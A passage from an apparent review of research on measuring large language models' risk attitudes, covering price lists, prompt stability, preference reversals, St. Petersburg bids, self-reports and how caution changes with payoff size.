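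2 ln 3 / |b₁|,

where b₁ is the coefficient on the sure amount. If b₁ is 0.5 per token, the switch is spread over about 4.4 tokens. If it is 5 per token, the switch takes less than half a token. Mikaelson and colleagues call a switch gradual when this distance is at least one step of the list.

A switch can look gradual just because the researcher has pooled trials that present the sure amount and the gamble in different orders. For example, a model that favours whichever option comes first might take a sure 8 tokens or more when the sure amount comes first, but only 12 or more when the gamble does. The switch is abrupt within each order. In the pooled data, however, the model takes the sure amount half the time at every step from 8 to 11, and the fitted certainty equivalent is about 9.5, the same as a risk-neutral model's. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore include the order of the options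 in the fit when they measure how gradual a switch is.

For a model that switches abruptly, as GPT-5.6 Sol does, the steps of the list limit the precision. A model that only compares expected values has no reason to prefer either option when the sure amount is exactly 10 tokens, so its habit at that one step determines its score:

| Choice when the sure amount is 10 tokens | Certainty equivalent | Apparent risk premium |
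|---|---|---|
| Always the sure amount | 9.5 | −5% |
| Each option half the time | 10 | 0% |
| Always the gamble | 10.5 | +5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 9.5 fits the top row, as do the scores of Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and several other models. Mikaelson and colleagues treat 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality. Llama 4 Maverick scored 10.44, close to the bottom row. Taken literally, these scores would make Llama risk-seeking and GPT-5.6 Sol slightly cautious, but the two models might differ only in how they break a tie.

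Most models seem to prefer the sure option when a gamble has the same expected value. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, six of seven models took such gambles in fewer than half of the trials. GPT-5 nano took them 14% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 26%, and Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5 both 38%. Only GPT-4o mini, at 57%, took them more often than not. Some of those gambles involved possible losses, so they are only loosely comparable to the token game, but the results make 9.5 an unsurprising score for a model that otherwise follows expected value.

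Smaller steps between the sure amounts reduce the problem. When Mikaelson and colleagues studied the size of the payoff, they used 41 sure amounts spaced 2.5% of the gamble's expected value apart. With that spacing, a model that took the sure amount when it equaled the gamble's expected value would have an apparent risk premium of only about −1.25%.

A price list for long shots would need to lower the probability by a fixed ratio from row to row, rather than by a fixed amount. Suppose a researcher takes the one-in-a-million ticket for $20 million, set against a sure $10, and varies the probability to find the threshold. A hundred evenly spaced probabilities from 0.1% to 10% would miss any threshold below one in 1,000. If each row instead halved the probability of the row before, about 20 rows would cover everything from one in 10 to one in 10 million and would locate the threshold to within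 a factor of two. This is less precise than a list that measures caution to within a few per cent, but it would be enough to distinguish a risk-neutral chooser, whose threshold is one in 2 million, from a square-root chooser, whose threshold is about one in 1,400, because the two thresholds are ten rows apart.

### Does the wording move the threshold?

A threshold is of little use for prediction if it depends on whether the question comes in a table or in a sentence. To test for this, Mikaelson and colleagues kept the gamble fixed and varied the order of the options, the format of the answer, and whether the model saw the eleven rows together or separately. They also wrote 37 versions of the prompt with the same content. Some give the probability as "5 in 10 times" or put the options in a code block, and others rewrite the instructions in legal language, as a drill sergeant's orders, or as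 a page from a detective novel. Another 31 versions differ only in one added sentence, which might say that the user's financial advisor will review the answer, that most people choose the uncertain option, or that it is Tuesday.

The researchers first tested fifteen OpenAI models from five generations, GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, with up to three sizes per generation. They varied the order, the answer format, the presentation of the rows and whether the model had to reason in writing before answering. Newer generations were generally steadier, both when the same prompt was repeated and when it changed, and larger models were steadier than smaller ones of the same generation. The researchers cannot explain the exceptions to this trend around GPT-5.4.

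The thresholds also changed. Among the full-size models, the average certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller models changed less steadily. The mini version rose from 7.23 at GPT-4 to 10.02 at GPT-4.1, and the nano version fell from 8.97 at GPT-4 to 7.06 at GPT-5.4. By GPT-5.6, every size was within half a token of risk neutrality.

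Four newer models, each from a different company, were tested on the larger set of variations. The table gives the results in tokens. The first row is the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent when the prompt stays the same. Every other row is the largest difference between the certainty equivalents from different versions, so a larger number means a less stable model.

| What changes | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
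|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeats of one prompt) | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Added sentence | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Order of the options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rows together or apart | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |

By Mikaelson and colleagues' own figures, Opus 5 is by far the least stable of the four models, though they write that it is the most stable. Showing Opus 5 the rows together instead of separately changes its certainty equivalent by almost 1.5 tokens, or 15% of the gamble's expected value. That is nearly as large as the change from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1. A researcher who used only one layout would have reported a precise figure for Opus 5's caution, with no sign that the other layout would give a different one.

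The zeros for the other three models are impressive, but they don't show that the thresholds never moved. The list uses steps of one token, so if a model switches abruptly, its true point of indifference could drift from 9.1 to 9.9 without changing any of its answers. For the rewritten prompts and the added sentences, the researchers also left out the fifth of the versions that strayed furthest, so a model could score zero even if up to seven of the 37 rewrites moved its threshold.

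Some of the added sentences may also be relevant to the choice. According to one, the tokens have no use, and according to another, they convert to computing credits for the model. A shift after the remark about Tuesday would plainly be a failure of prompt stability. But a chooser could reasonably become more careful on learning that the tokens are worth something, so a shift after the remark about computing credits might be sensible.

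### Stability through calculation

Models became steadier and more risk-neutral at the same time. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest this is because newer models increasingly answer by calculating expected values and picking the larger one. The calculation gives the same result whether the prompt is in legal language or baby talk, and choosing this way is by definition risk-neutral. A steady certainty equivalent would then result from the arithmetic, not from a settled attitude to risk.

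Their evidence is that the older GPT models came closer to expected value when they saw all the rows together than when they saw each one alone, and closer when they reasoned in writing than when they gave only an answer. Both conditions make the calculation easier. The evidence from written reasoning is more convincing, because seeing all the rows together also reveals that the sure amounts run from 5 to 15, and a model that merely switched in the middle of that range would look risk-neutral without calculating anything. A list that ran from 2 to 12 tokens would separate the two explanations, because its middle is 7 instead of 10.

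The older models could already calculate expected value, but the newer ones more often based their choices on it. Mikaelson and colleagues had two other language models classify the written reasoning behind 13,538 choices of the option with the lower expected value, taken mostly from realistic scenarios in fields such as medicine and farming. Every model except GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 and Llama 3.3 had stated an expected value in at least 93% of these replies, and the stated value was rarely wrong. The older models more often let details of the story outweigh it. Among GPT's expected-value choices, the share made without any regard to the story rose from 35% in GPT-4o to 93% in GPT-5.6.

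A model can also be stable without following expected value. In scenarios where a bad result triggered a stated disaster, such as a bridge closing or the authorities seizing a bank, models were cautious, and rewording the prompt shifted their certainty equivalents by only 1% to 6% of the range of sure amounts. In scenarios where a bad result was only a lower number, such as less revenue or fewer trips, models were just as cautious, but rewording shifted their certainty equivalents by 15% to 24%. The researchers tentatively suggest that a model is stable when the prompt leaves it with a single obvious rule, such as "maximise the expected value" or "never let the bridge close".

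On this reading, a stable certainty equivalent in the token game shows which rule the model applies in that game, and the model may apply a different rule in another setting. Almost no rewording affected GPT-5.6 Sol, but it becomes more cautious as the payoffs grow to millions of dollars, and it is markedly cautious when it manages a pension fund. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that price lists with fitted certainty equivalents are not a reliable way to profile a model's attitude to risk, and they use broader summaries over many settings instead.

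Every gamble in these tests had even odds, so the results don't show whether a model would also follow expected value on long shots. If it multiplies the probability by the payoff and compares the result with the stake, its threshold curve should follow expected value down to the smallest probabilities, and it would pay $10 for any chance of $20 million better than one in 2 million. But it may follow expected value only because an even chance of 20 tokens looks like a textbook exercise, in which case its choices in the token game don't indicate how it would treat long shots.

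### Reasoning and conversational models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found a similar link between calculation and stability by comparing different kinds of models. They presented gambles to 20 models, some unfinished versions from successive stages of training, and to 360 people in the United States. Their benchmark was an imaginary chooser who always takes the option with the higher expected value.

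The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which their makers trained to work through problems step by step, had correlations with the benchmark between 0.86 and 1. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Ge and colleagues class as conversational, had correlations below 0.5. Neither group closely matched the human answers, and the highest correlation with them was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. People's choices hardly followed expected value, with a correlation of 0.14, probably because the researchers picked gambles on which people are known to depart from it.

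Swapping the order of the two options, turning gains into losses or asking for an explanation made little difference to the reasoning models' answers, but all three changed the conversational models' answers considerably. The threshold measured for GPT-4.1 would therefore depend on which order and wording the researcher chose, while the choice would barely matter for GPT-5.1.

The researchers compared pairs of open-weight models and concluded that training in mathematical reasoning is a key factor in the difference between conversational and reasoning models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaves like a conversational model, while a version of it trained for mathematics behaves like a reasoning model. The Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B pairs differ in the same way. Among the Olmo models, the later stages of training had no systematic effect, so the difference probably comes from the earliest stage, where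 the model learns from worked examples.

Most conversational models came closer to expected value when asked for a one-sentence explanation, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them further away again. This seems to conflict with Mikaelson and colleagues' finding that written reasoning made older GPT models more risk-neutral. However, Mikaelson and colleagues asked for the reasoning before the answer, while Ge and colleagues asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, so a model that wrote its letter first had already chosen before it wrote out the mathematics. Ge and colleagues did not test whether the order of choosing and explaining matters, though this would be easy to check.

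The evidence comes from only three pairs of gambles. The first compares a 33% chance of $100 with a 34% chance of $96, the second an 80% chance of $5,000 with a sure $3,500, and the third a 10% chance of $7 with a 20% chance of $4. Each pair also has a version with losses instead of gains. A split this wide would probably hold up with more questions, but the lowest probability tested is 10%, so the split concerns ordinary odds rather than long shots.

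*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) shows most clearly how much wording alone can change a model's choices. It compared choices worded as gains with choices worded as losses. In the baseline condition, GPT-4.1 took the safe option in every run under gain wording and in 38% of runs under loss wording. Llama 4 Maverick had the largest drop of the six models, from 84% to 5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the smallest, from 97% to 70%. Llama 4 Maverick scored 10.44 in the token game, which is practically risk-neutral. All the outcomes in that game are gains, and the score gave no indication that loss wording could move the model from mostly safe choices to almost none.

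### Choosing and pricing

A researcher can ask the model to name a selling price for a gamble instead of using a price list. That price should equal the model's certainty equivalent, so one question would replace eleven. The May 2026 experiment described earlier, with 25,920 calls to four models, shows why this shortcut is risky.

The experiment used 28 pairs of gambles, each with one gamble that offered a likelier but smaller prize than the other. For every pair, the experimenter asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview three questions: which gamble the model preferred and, in two separate questions, one for each gamble, at what price it would sell. Each question was a separate call, so the model could not see its other answers. The experimenter asked each question ten times, in three wordings and at both the provider's lowest and highest reasoning settings.

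The *inconsistency rate* is the chance that a randomly drawn choice and a randomly drawn pair of prices rank the two gambles differently. Suppose a model chooses the likelier prize in 9 of 10 tries but prices it higher in only 4 of 10. The chance that it chooses the likelier prize but prices the larger one higher is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The chance of the opposite mismatch is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the inconsistency rate is 58%.

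In the main wording, the average mismatch rate was 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. In most mismatches, models chose the likelier small prize but put a higher price on the less likely large prize. This happened in 38.9% of cases at the lowest settings and 25.4% at the highest, while the reverse happened in 9.5% and 5.3%. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found the same pattern, known as *preference reversal*, in people in the early 1970s.

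Some of this could be noise. If a model's prices ranked the gambles at random, its inconsistency rate would be 50% whatever it chose. If it also chose the likelier prize 80% of the time, the mismatches would split into 40% and 10%, almost exactly the split at the lowest settings. These totals alone therefore do not rule out that the low-effort prices were close to arbitrary. The prices were not arbitrary in general, because the inconsistency rate was low on eight further pairs in which one gamble was plainly better. The inconsistency arises when a model has to weigh a better chance against a bigger prize, which is the tradeoff every threshold measures.

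At the highest settings, the rate was far below 50%, so random pricing can no longer explain the mismatches. Those that remained were still in the same direction by nearly five to one. All four models became more consistent with more reasoning, Claude the most and GPT-5.5 the least. Longer replies might explain part of the gain, because the average visible answer grew from about 47 tokens to 452. However, Gemini improved even though its visible answers became slightly shorter.

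One possible cause is that asking a model to choose between bets draws its attention to the chance of winning, while asking it to name a price draws its attention to the size of the prize, since both are sums of money. Another is that the models reproduce descriptions of preference reversal in their training data. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

Choosing and pricing can give a model two different thresholds for the same bet. In the earlier example, an assistant must pick between two sales leads, one with an 80% chance of a $300 job and the other with a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. With the first lead held fixed, the assistant's threshold is how likely the $1,400 job must be before it would pursue that lead instead. By expected value, this is about 17%. If the assistant chooses the $300 lead at the stated odds, its threshold is above 20%, but if it also puts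 a higher price on the $1,400 lead, its prices imply a threshold below 20%. A coherent chooser could not have both thresholds, and neither method is obviously the right way to measure them.

If the pattern extends to tiny probabilities, a model will look more willing to take long shots when it names prices than when it chooses between options. For example, it might price the one-in-a-million ticket at $15 but choose a sure $10 over it. Nobody has shown that the pattern extends that far. The largest prizes in the experiment's gambles were between about $10 and $33, so the contrast between a likely prize and a large one was mild.

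### Asking models to describe themselves

An even easier method is to give the model a questionnaire about its willingness to take risks. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested whether such answers are related to behaviour in four open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two standard psychological games. In one, the player turns over cards for points until deciding to stop or hitting a losing card. In the other, the player pumps up a balloon that is worth more as it grows but may burst.

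Kocielnik and colleagues compared the two kinds of answer and also used *activation steering*, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal state while it works. They applied the same pattern during the questionnaires and the games. Patterns derived from descriptions of risk-loving people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire. In the games, these patterns had no clear effect in any of 40 combinations. Patterns derived from the model's own bold and timid moves changed play in all 16 combinations but barely changed the questionnaire answers.

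A model's description of itself as cautious is therefore poor evidence about its thresholds, at least for models of this size. A pattern taken from a model's choices in one of the two games also kept only about 7% of its effect in the other, although both involve deciding how far to push one's luck. If two such similar tasks depend on largely separate parts of a model's workings, a threshold measured with one kind of bet may not carry over to another. However, *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) found that five of six larger models kept nearly the same order of caution across drone navigation, medical triage and investment, with Grok 4 the exception.

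### Stated odds and past outcomes

All the methods so far give the model the odds. Outside a laboratory, decision-makers more often have a record of past outcomes, such as which research projects paid off or how often a type of loan went bad. Ge and colleagues therefore gave their models each gamble in two forms. One prompt states the payoffs and probabilities. The other lists 20 or 100 past payoffs, which the researchers drew at random from the same gamble, and the model has to estimate the odds itself. Ge and colleagues call the difference between the resulting choices the *description–history gap*.

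Every leading model tested moved away from expected value when it had to rely on a history instead of stated odds. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 moved only a little and Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat more, while the conversational models moved a lot. Most of the open-weight reasoning models also showed a large gap between the two formats. People, by contrast, came closer to expected value with histories than with stated odds.

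Part of the difficulty comes from the histories themselves. A gamble with a 10% chance of winning shows no wins in about 12% of histories of 20 payoffs, and a model that took such a history at face value would treat the gamble as worthless even if its arithmetic were correct. Lack of room in the prompt does not explain the gap, since even 100 payoffs take up a small fraction of what these models can read, and many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20.

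This problem is much worse for long shots. A history of 100 draws from a one-in-a-million lottery has about one chance in 10,000 of containing a win. The history would nearly always be 100 zeros, just as it would if the lottery had no prize, so a researcher could not infer the model's probability threshold from a refusal to bet. If a win did appear, the history would suggest odds of one in 100, which are 10,000 times too good. Researchers can use past outcomes to measure a threshold at ordinary odds, but at very small probabilities they have to state the odds and hope that the model treats them as accurate.

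## Do models' choices move the right way when odds and payoffs change?

When two options appear in the same prompt and one is clearly better, models almost always favor it. The most thorough evidence comes from Buchanan and Foster, who gave twelve models a series of portfolio choices in June 2026. Each prompt describes two investment portfolios, A and B, by their expected returns (from 2% to 18%) and standard deviations (from 10% to 55%). The standard deviation measures how widely possible returns spread around their average. The model replies with a single letter, without reasoning first. Seven models were open-weight, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, and five were closed, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

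None of these portfolios is a long-shot bet. The prompts state no probabilities, and the choice is always between ordinary amounts of return and risk.

### Six tests of portfolio choice

Buchanan and Foster scored each model on six indices that run from 0 to 1.

| Index | What a perfect score means | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model always answers with one of the letters on offer | 0.758 | 1.000 |
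| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely to be chosen | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and less spread is always the likelier choice | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | A model that favors A over B and B over C also favors A over C | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | As a portfolio improves from worse than a fixed alternative to better, the model passes through indifference | 1.000 | 1.000 |
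| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a third, clearly worse portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122 | 0.920 |

For the last four indices, they presented the options in both orders and averaged the results, which cancels any fixed preference for a position.

The perfect monotonicity scores are encouraging, but they measure a slightly different kind of monotonicity from the one a threshold needs. Buchanan and Foster write that the models respect stochastic dominance. Yet a portfolio with a higher average and a smaller spread need not stochastically dominate the other, and they acknowledge that a risk-seeking chooser could reasonably prefer the wider spread. The two standards differ on long shots. Raising the chance of winning $20 million from one in a million to two in a million clearly improves the bet. It doubles the average winnings from $20 to $40,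 but it also raises the standard deviation from about $20,000 to about $28,000. A model that had learned to weigh average against spread could therefore turn down better odds.

The formula that Buchanan and Foster fitted to the choices has the same problem. It gives a return of x percentage points the utility

u(x) = x − βx²,

where a positive β means risk aversion. Every model had a positive β, from about 0.003 to 0.011. With β at 0.004, a typical value, utility peaks at a return of 125% and then falls, and any return above 250% counts as worse than nothing. This does no harm among portfolios with modest returns. But a chooser who applied the formula to a lottery ticket would like the ticket less as the odds improved, so the fitted β cannot be used to draw a threshold curve for long shots.

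Each of the three comparisons in the transitivity test was a separate prompt, so the models had to stay consistent without seeing their other answers. Eleven of the twelve models scored at least 0.957. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857, so its preferences were intransitive in about one in seven sets of comparisons. Buchanan and Foster had to estimate its preferences from 25 sampled answers per question, so chance may explain some of these failures, although both OpenAI models scored 1.000 with the same number of samples.

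Models do less well by a stricter standard. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests for *strong stochastic transitivity*, which takes into account how often a model prefers one option to another. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. A model that picked A over C only 60% of the time would pass Buchanan and Foster's test but fail this one. Every pairing of model and dataset in the study had more violations than chance would produce, and neither prompt wording nor option order could explain them. The study used choices such as moral dilemmas, not gambles, so its findings do not contradict the portfolio results. However, they show that a model can rank options almost consistently even when the strength of its preferences does not fit a single scale.

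For the continuity score, Buchanan and Foster gradually changed one portfolio from worse than a fixed alternative to better, and counted a success if the model's preference switched at least once along the way. A model with a single threshold would switch exactly once, but a model that switched back and forth five times would also succeed.

### Position and irrelevant options

The models did worst when something changed that should not have mattered. The reflexivity index is

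1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B)),

which equals twice the share of the less popular letter. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.836, so with two identical portfolios it split its choices about 58 to 42. Qwen 3 14B scored 0.001, so it chose the same letter about 99.95% of the time. Six of the seven open-weight models leaned towards the first option, and Gemma 4 leaned the other way. Buchanan and Foster point out that this costs nothing when the portfolios are identical, and fine-tuning one model nearly removed it.

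Adding a third option that was worse than both original options also changed the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. The independence index is 2/(1 + exp(|D|)), where D is the change in the logarithm of those odds. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15. The best score, 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, means they changed by about 17%.

Llama looks far steadier than Gemma on these scores largely because it reacts less to any advantage. With risk held equal, an extra percentage point of return multiplies Gemma's odds of choosing an option by about 4.4 and Llama's by only 1.04. Dividing the third option's effect by this sensitivity, both in log odds, gives the extra return that would cancel the effect, roughly 1.8 percentage points for Gemma and 4 for Llama. The conversion is approximate because it starts from average scores, but it suggests that the third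 option would move Llama's switching point further than Gemma's.

Buchanan and Foster observe that these shifts seldom change which option a model prefers, except when it is close to indifferent. A threshold is by definition a point of indifference, so position and irrelevant options have the most influence there. A model can rank clearly unequal portfolios perfectly, and its threshold can still move when a researcher adds an option to the menu.

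### Bidding on an endless coin game

The portfolio tests always offered the model a direct comparison. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead asked 28 models to put a price on one game at a time. It used the St. Petersburg game, now with prizes in dollars, so a player whose first heads comes on toss n wins 2ⁿ dollars. Each possible toss adds (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = $1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. But half of all games pay only $2, and one in 16 pays more than $16.

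Huang and colleagues explained the rules in the prompt and asked for a single number, the most the model would pay to play. Nearly all of the 28 models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, answered with their reasoning mode off. Each model was asked 30 times at a temperature of 0.7 and ten times at 0, and the researchers took the median of its bids at each setting. 26 models gave a finite bid at 0.7, and the median across models was $10. At 0, 25 did, and the median was $20.

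People often make low bids like these, and several coherent rules produce them. A chooser with logarithmic utility would pay about $11 with savings of $1,000 and about $21 with savings of $1 million. A chooser who ignores probabilities below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 would count only the first 13 tosses and pay $13.

Huang and colleagues then changed the rules so that the game ends after 20 tosses. Each of the 20 tosses adds $1 to the expected value, and the payout of 2²⁰ dollars for 20 straight tails adds another $1, for a total of $21. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of the 28 models gave bids in a category that includes both bids of exactly $21 and infinite or impossible bids. At a temperature of 0, 25 did.

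In a bid of $21, $2 comes from the top prize of $1,048,576, which has a 1 in 524,288 chance. A model that bids the full amount therefore gives that tiny chance its full weight in expected value. The bid may simply be the answer to a familiar calculation, but this is one of the few results where the probabilities are actually small.

### A shorter game at a higher price

The trouble is how the two bids fit together. The games pay the same amount whenever heads comes up within 20 tosses, and the full game pays more if it does not:

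| What happens | Chance | Full game | 20-toss game |
|---|---|---|---|
| First heads on toss n, up to toss 20 | 1/2ⁿ | 2ⁿ dollars | 2ⁿ dollars |
| Twenty tails in a row | 1 in 1,048,576 | $2,097,152 or more | $1,048,576 |

The full game therefore dominates the 20-toss version, so nobody who prefers more money to less should pay more for the 20-toss version, whatever their attitude to risk. A model that bids $10 for the full game and $21 for the 20-toss version is offering $11 more for the game that lacks the best prizes.

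Huang and colleagues report summary figures instead of each model's bids, but these are enough to work out the minimum number of models that bid more for the shorter game than for the full one. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 models made finite bids on the full game with a median of $10, so at least 13 bid $10 or less. Only two of the 28 models fell outside the $21 category for the shorter game, so at least 11 bid more for it. At a temperature of 0, at least 13 models bid $20 or less for the full game and three fell outside the $21 category for the shorter one, so at least ten bid more for the shorter game.

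Doubt about the host's ability to pay would justify the low bid only if it applied just to the game with no limit, and made that game's host about 2,000 times poorer than the host of the limited game. If a host can pay at most 2ᵏ dollars, the game is worth k + 1 dollars to a risk-neutral player. A $10 bid therefore fits a host with $512, while the $21 bid requires a host with over $1 million.

Ignorance of the mathematics does not explain the bids either. Huang and colleagues excluded models that could not calculate the game's expected value, and one version of their prompt asked for the expected value before the bid. Even then, 23 of the 28 models made finite bids on the full game, with a median of $10 at a temperature of 0 and $20 at 0.7. At both temperatures, 25 models still matched the mathematical benchmark for the shorter game. By the same counting, at least nine models bid more for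 the shorter game than for the full game immediately after calculating what each was worth.

In the 20-toss game, the models bid the expected value they calculate. In the full game the expected value is infinite, which gives them no usable bid, so they seem to switch to another rule. Huang and colleagues suggest that this rule could be a learned sense of what a reasonable bid looks like, or a general habit of caution, but their experiment does not show which. Using either the expected value or the other rule for both games would be coherent, but switching between them is not. Asking the models to imagine being human hardly helped, since 27 of the 28 stayed in the same category for the shorter game at a temperature of 0.

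### More plays and more money

Two further variants gave the models a budget. In the first, the model had $10,000 and could play the full game 100 times at the same price each time, so it could afford at most $100 per play. At a temperature of 0, 15 of the 28 models bid the full $100, and at 0.7, 13 did. A player who pays $100 for each of the 100 plays has a 1% to 3% chance of winning back the $10,000, because doing so almost always takes a single prize of at least $8,192.

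Bidding somewhat more for repeated play makes sense because a player with 100 tries is more likely to hit a large prize. A risk-neutral player would also bid the whole $100, but would set no limit on the price of a single game either, and most models did set one. Huang and colleagues judged the effect of repetition by comparing these bids with bids for one game by a player who has $100. The two cases differ in both the number of plays and the player's total wealth, so the comparison cannot show how much of any increase came from repetition.

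In the second variant, the model plays once and has either $100 or $10,000. At both temperatures, 13 of the 28 models were classed as staking the full sum or bidding without limit. The chance of making a profit is 1 in 64 on a $100 stake and 1 in 8,192 on a $10,000 stake. At most three models bid without limit in the original game, so at least ten of these 13 had given a finite price before the prompt mentioned a budget. With a budget, a model that calculates that the game is worth more than any price has a finite maximum it can bid.

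Five of the other models raised their bids moderately when they had more money, which Huang and colleagues call human-like. Another ten changed their bids little or not at all, and Huang and colleagues class these models as only partly rational. But an unchanged bid can be coherent, because under constant absolute risk aversion wealth doesn't affect a gamble's value. Even a chooser with logarithmic utility would raise the bid only from about $8 to about $14 when wealth grew from $100 to $10,000.

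In another version, the model takes the role of an agricultural sorter, a nurse or a computer systems manager, jobs with average wages ranging from about $37,000 to $235,000. Only four models at a temperature of 0 and six at 0.7 bid steadily more as the income rose. This result should also be read with caution, because the other models' bids would be coherent if they stayed the same, but hard to explain by wealth if they rose and then fell.

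### When the model has to judge the odds

All these prompts state the payoffs and either state the probabilities or describe a fair coin. In most real decisions, someone has to estimate the chance of success from evidence. A model with a fixed threshold will still behave incoherently if its estimate falls when the evidence gets better, because it may accept a bet on weak evidence and refuse the same bet on stronger evidence.

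*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) uses "dose-response checks" to test whether models' probability estimates move the right way as the evidence changes. Each scenario has four steps, with evidence that points progressively further in one direction, and the model estimates the probability of an outcome at each step. For instance, a scenario might describe a student who has reviewed a quarter of the course, then half, then three-quarters, then all of it. The estimated chance of passing should rise each time. A reversal is a step where the estimate moves the wrong way.

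In English, five models had reversal rates between 28% and 33%. Cho and Koshiyama tested three of them in ten languages:

| Model | English | Lowest of ten languages | Highest of ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 26% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 29% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33% | 32% | 47% |

Random estimates would go the wrong way about half the time, so Gemini's worst result is close to chance. The others are better than chance but still go the wrong way on roughly one step in three. But the same five models broke a simpler rule, that two things happening together cannot be more likely than one of them alone, in at most 10% of the English tests.

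Cho and Koshiyama suggest that post-training corrects violations of one-step rules more easily than inconsistency over a series of steps. The size of the steps may also matter. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to evidence in the right direction on average, raising their estimates by 13 to 15 points after one added sentence of good news and lowering them by 7 to 10 after one of bad news. If a step in the evidence is worth only a few points, random variation between answers could easily reverse the expected change.

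The wording of the question also affects the estimates. Cho and Koshiyama asked models for the chance of success and the chance of failure in separate prompts. The two should add up to 100%, but GPT-5.4's answers added up to about 110% on average and Claude Opus 4.6's to about 95%. When a scenario stated the probability, such as a 25% acceptance rate, every model reported it correctly, so the errors arise when the model has to form the estimate itself.

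This evidence concerns ordinary odds, with reasonable estimates in the main scenarios between 20% and 80%. Models answer in whole numbers from 0 to 100, so they cannot express the difference between one in 1,000 and one in a million. A ten-point error would be far larger than the probability of a long shot.

Models' decisions look more orderly than the reversals suggest when the models estimate the odds themselves. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave medical cases to DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5. The model estimated the probability that a patient had a condition in one conversation, and in another it saw the same case and chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The researchers sorted the cases into five bands by estimated probability and checked whether the model's actions shifted in the right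 direction between bands.

The models' choices clearly moved the right way in nine of the 16 combinations of model and medical task. In another six, the results were consistent with choices that moved the right way or stayed the same. In the remaining one, Llama 4 Scout on childhood fevers, they moved slightly the wrong way. The test is generous, since a model passes if any set of values for the three actions would make its choices orderly. It also averages over many patients, which hides small reversals between similar cases. In all 16 combinations, the model's actions contained information about the patient's true condition that its stated probability left out. A threshold calculated from the stated probabilities would therefore only approximate the one the model acts on.

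### One prompt or several

The clearest failures are inconsistencies between a model's answers to separate prompts. The prompt for the 20-toss game does not include the model's bid for the full game, and the prompt for one step of evidence does not include its estimate for the previous step. By contrast, when both portfolios appeared in the same prompt, Buchanan and Foster found no violations of monotonicity.

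Models can stay consistent across separate prompts, however. The models were nearly transitive across separate portfolio questions, and they seldom contradicted themselves on the plainly unequal gambles in *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*. In both cases every prompt contained finite numbers, so a model could stay consistent by repeating the same calculation. It can't do this when the calculation works for only one of the options, as in the coin games, or when it has to supply the probabilities itself. If this explanation is right, models should treat a ticket with printed odds and a fixed prize more consistently than a research project that might cure a disease.

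A direct test of this explanation would be to offer both coin games in one prompt and have the model choose. If the models that bid more for the shorter game then picked the full one, they would be violating dominance when pricing the games separately but not when choosing between them.

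## Do models grow more cautious as the payoffs grow?

Several recent models grow more cautious as the payoffs grow, at least at even odds. Mikaelson and colleagues scaled up the payoffs of a coin-flip gamble a millionfold, from $5 or $15 to $5 million or $15 million. At each size, they used the 41-step price list described earlier and repeated each question 50 times.

| Model | Risk premium at $10 | Risk premium at $10 million | Certainty equivalent of the $10 million gamble |
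|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −10% | −24% | $7.6 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | about −5% | about −15% | $8.5 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about −5% | about −15% | $8.5 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about −8% | $9.2 million |
| Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero | about $10 million |
| Qwen3-8B | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero | about $10 million |

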